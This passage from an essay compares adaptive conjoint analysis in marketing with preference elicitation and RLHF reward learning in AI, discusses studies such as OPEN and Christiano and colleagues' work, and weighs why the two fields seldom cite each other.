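5. The software updates the distribution after the answer, using the Bradley–Terry model, and picks another pair.

In conjoint terms, the language model chooses the attributes and writes the product descriptions, and a standard adaptive design selects the comparisons. Choosing two features out of ten gives 45 possible options and 990 distinct pairs of options, few enough for the software to score them all. The ranking in the first step also replaces the importance ratings that ACA collects from respondents. This saves the respondent's time, but the ranking then describes readers in general, not the person answering.

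Handa and colleagues tested OPEN with about 40 people in each condition. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose the article they preferred in each of 15 pairs, based on headlines and opening paragraphs from the New York Times. The score was the improvement in predictions since the start, added up over the session, so fast learning counted for more. OPEN's designed questions did better than pairwise questions that GPT-4 wrote without any experimental design. GPT-4 was also worse than the statistical model at predicting preferences from the answers to the designed questions. The strongest alternative was GPT-4 asking open-ended questions, which a conjoint survey can't easily ask.

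Handa and colleagues describe their question design as Bayesian optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics, and credit their choice model to Bradley and Terry. But they built directly on *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), which does mention conjoint analysis. That paper lists it first among eleven research areas but cites only one source for it, a 1978 review by Paul Green and V. Srinivasan that is older than nearly all the conjoint research on adaptive questions. The same passage suggests that active learning, a part of machine learning, is perhaps the most relevant area.

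### What conjoint researchers have borrowed

Marketing researchers borrow a good deal from machine learning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Marketing* (2017) used inverse reinforcement learning to infer customers' preferences from their purchases. Dew uses Bayesian optimization, a way of searching for good options in few trials, to choose the next question. About 20 of the 47 references in Dew's paper are to machine learning, including work on neural networks, image recognition and recommendation systems.

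None of those 47 concerns robots or language models that learn from comparisons. The only robotics paper is about tuning a robot's controller safely. Dew's paper shares only one reference with Bıyık and colleagues, a general survey of active learning by Burr Settles. This small overlap is more surprising than it would be for an ordinary conjoint study. Images and text don't come with a list of attributes, so Dew needs a model to supply the features and a way to ask good questions about them, as RLHF researchers do.

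Researchers in each field seem to borrow general tools but overlook the other field's experience with the same problem. Dew borrowed machine learning methods that work on many kinds of data, and reward learning researchers borrowed statistical theorems that hold for any experiment.

### Possible reasons for the separation

Researchers seldom explain why they didn't cite something, so most of the reasons have to be inferred. There is some direct evidence for one of them, which is different vocabulary. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Marketing* points out that learning people's preferences from their behaviour is called customer choice in marketing and psychology, preference elicitation in statistical decision making, and inverse reinforcement learning in AI. A roboticist who searches for "reward learning" is therefore unlikely to come across part-worths. But it is still an inference that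 the different names kept the researchers apart, and shared vocabulary doesn't always help. Dzyabura and Hauser put "active machine learning" in the title of their 2011 paper, and none of the seven AI works cites it.

Where the papers appeared probably matters less than it seems. AI researchers publish mainly at conferences and marketing researchers mainly in journals. But the AI works don't cite Chapelle and Harchaoui's paper, although it appeared at a machine learning conference, and roboticists found Krishnan's paper although it was published in a management journal.

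The age of the papers may matter more. Of the 35 works that Zhao and Jun cite, 24 date from 2020 or later. Two are classics, by Bradley and Terry (1952) and by Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960). Only two date from between 1961 and 2009, when marketing researchers did most of the relevant conjoint work. If other researchers also cite mainly classics and recent papers, they will tend to leave out a 2004 paper on conjoint analysis. This is only one list, though, and a longer one, such as Mukherjee and colleagues', has more from the years in between.

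Conjoint surveys are also much smaller than most machine learning problems. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged "a large literature on preference elicitation" and described their contribution as making such techniques practical for modern reinforcement learning. That was a reasonable distinction, because a method designed for 20 part-worths may not work for a neural network that processes video. But size can't explain why robotics papers rarely cite conjoint research. The reward in Bıyık's driving simulations had four features in one version and ten in another, which would make a small conjoint study. Even Mukherjee and colleagues compressed text to 36 or 100 features before testing their designs.

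Early RLHF researchers had little financial reason to look for better questions. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons of short video clips took about five hours of work, worth $36 at the US minimum wage, or less than a cent per comparison. They estimated that computing for the same experiment cost about $25, and concluded that reducing the number of labels further would gain little. Respondents in Toubia and Hauser's drug studies cost $450 each, or about $28 per answer if each answered 16 questions. At that price, a marketing researcher has a strong incentive to read about question design.

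Cheap labels have become a weaker explanation. Zhao and Jun begin by noting that human labels are expensive, especially in medicine, where each one may need an expert. According to Stanford's slides, well-chosen comparisons could save 80% of the annotation cost. Researchers who care this much about the number of labels still don't cite conjoint analysis, which had the same concern decades earlier, so cheap labels can explain only how the separation began.

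Common sources explain more of the separation, because AI researchers directly cite the works from which both fields inherited the choice model and the theory of experimental design. Christiano and colleagues credit their choice model to Bradley and Terry, and also cite Luce, Roger Shepard (a psychologist) and Arpad Elo, who devised the chess ratings. Mukherjee and colleagues and Zhao and Jun both cite Kiefer and Wolfowitz for their designs. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025), a paper on RLHF, cites the economist Gerard Debreu's 1960 review of Luce's book, an early source of the objection that the red and blue buses illustrate. A researcher who has these works can derive Fisher information for a choice question without reading any marketing research.

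AI researchers who got stuck could also find help within their own field. Mukherjee and colleagues use a worst-case approach to get around the unknown weights, and they cite five earlier papers that did something similar. These are mostly about RLHF and bandit problems, in which a program learns which options pay off by trying them. Marketing's answers to the same difficulty, such as pretests and managers' estimates, would have been useful to compare, but the paper could be finished without them. Operations researchers, by contrast, cited the polyhedral papers because they needed a way to describe uncertainty without probabilities and those papers had one.

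If common sources are the main reason, AI researchers should have arrived independently at the conjoint results that follow from the mathematics and missed those that came from watching people answer surveys. This is roughly what happened. Partial pooling, questions aimed at a decision, and designs that depend on unknown weights all follow from the model, and AI researchers developed their own versions of all three. Even the protection against endogeneity bias in Zhao and Jun's algorithm came from a condition in a theorem, not from a failed survey. But a roboticist could not have learned from a 1960 theorem that people predict their own choices better when they may have to live with the result, or that ACA made a $16 handle look as if it were worth $28. Researchers learned these things by running surveys, so AI researchers who go straight from their own field to the founding statistics papers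 will not come across them.
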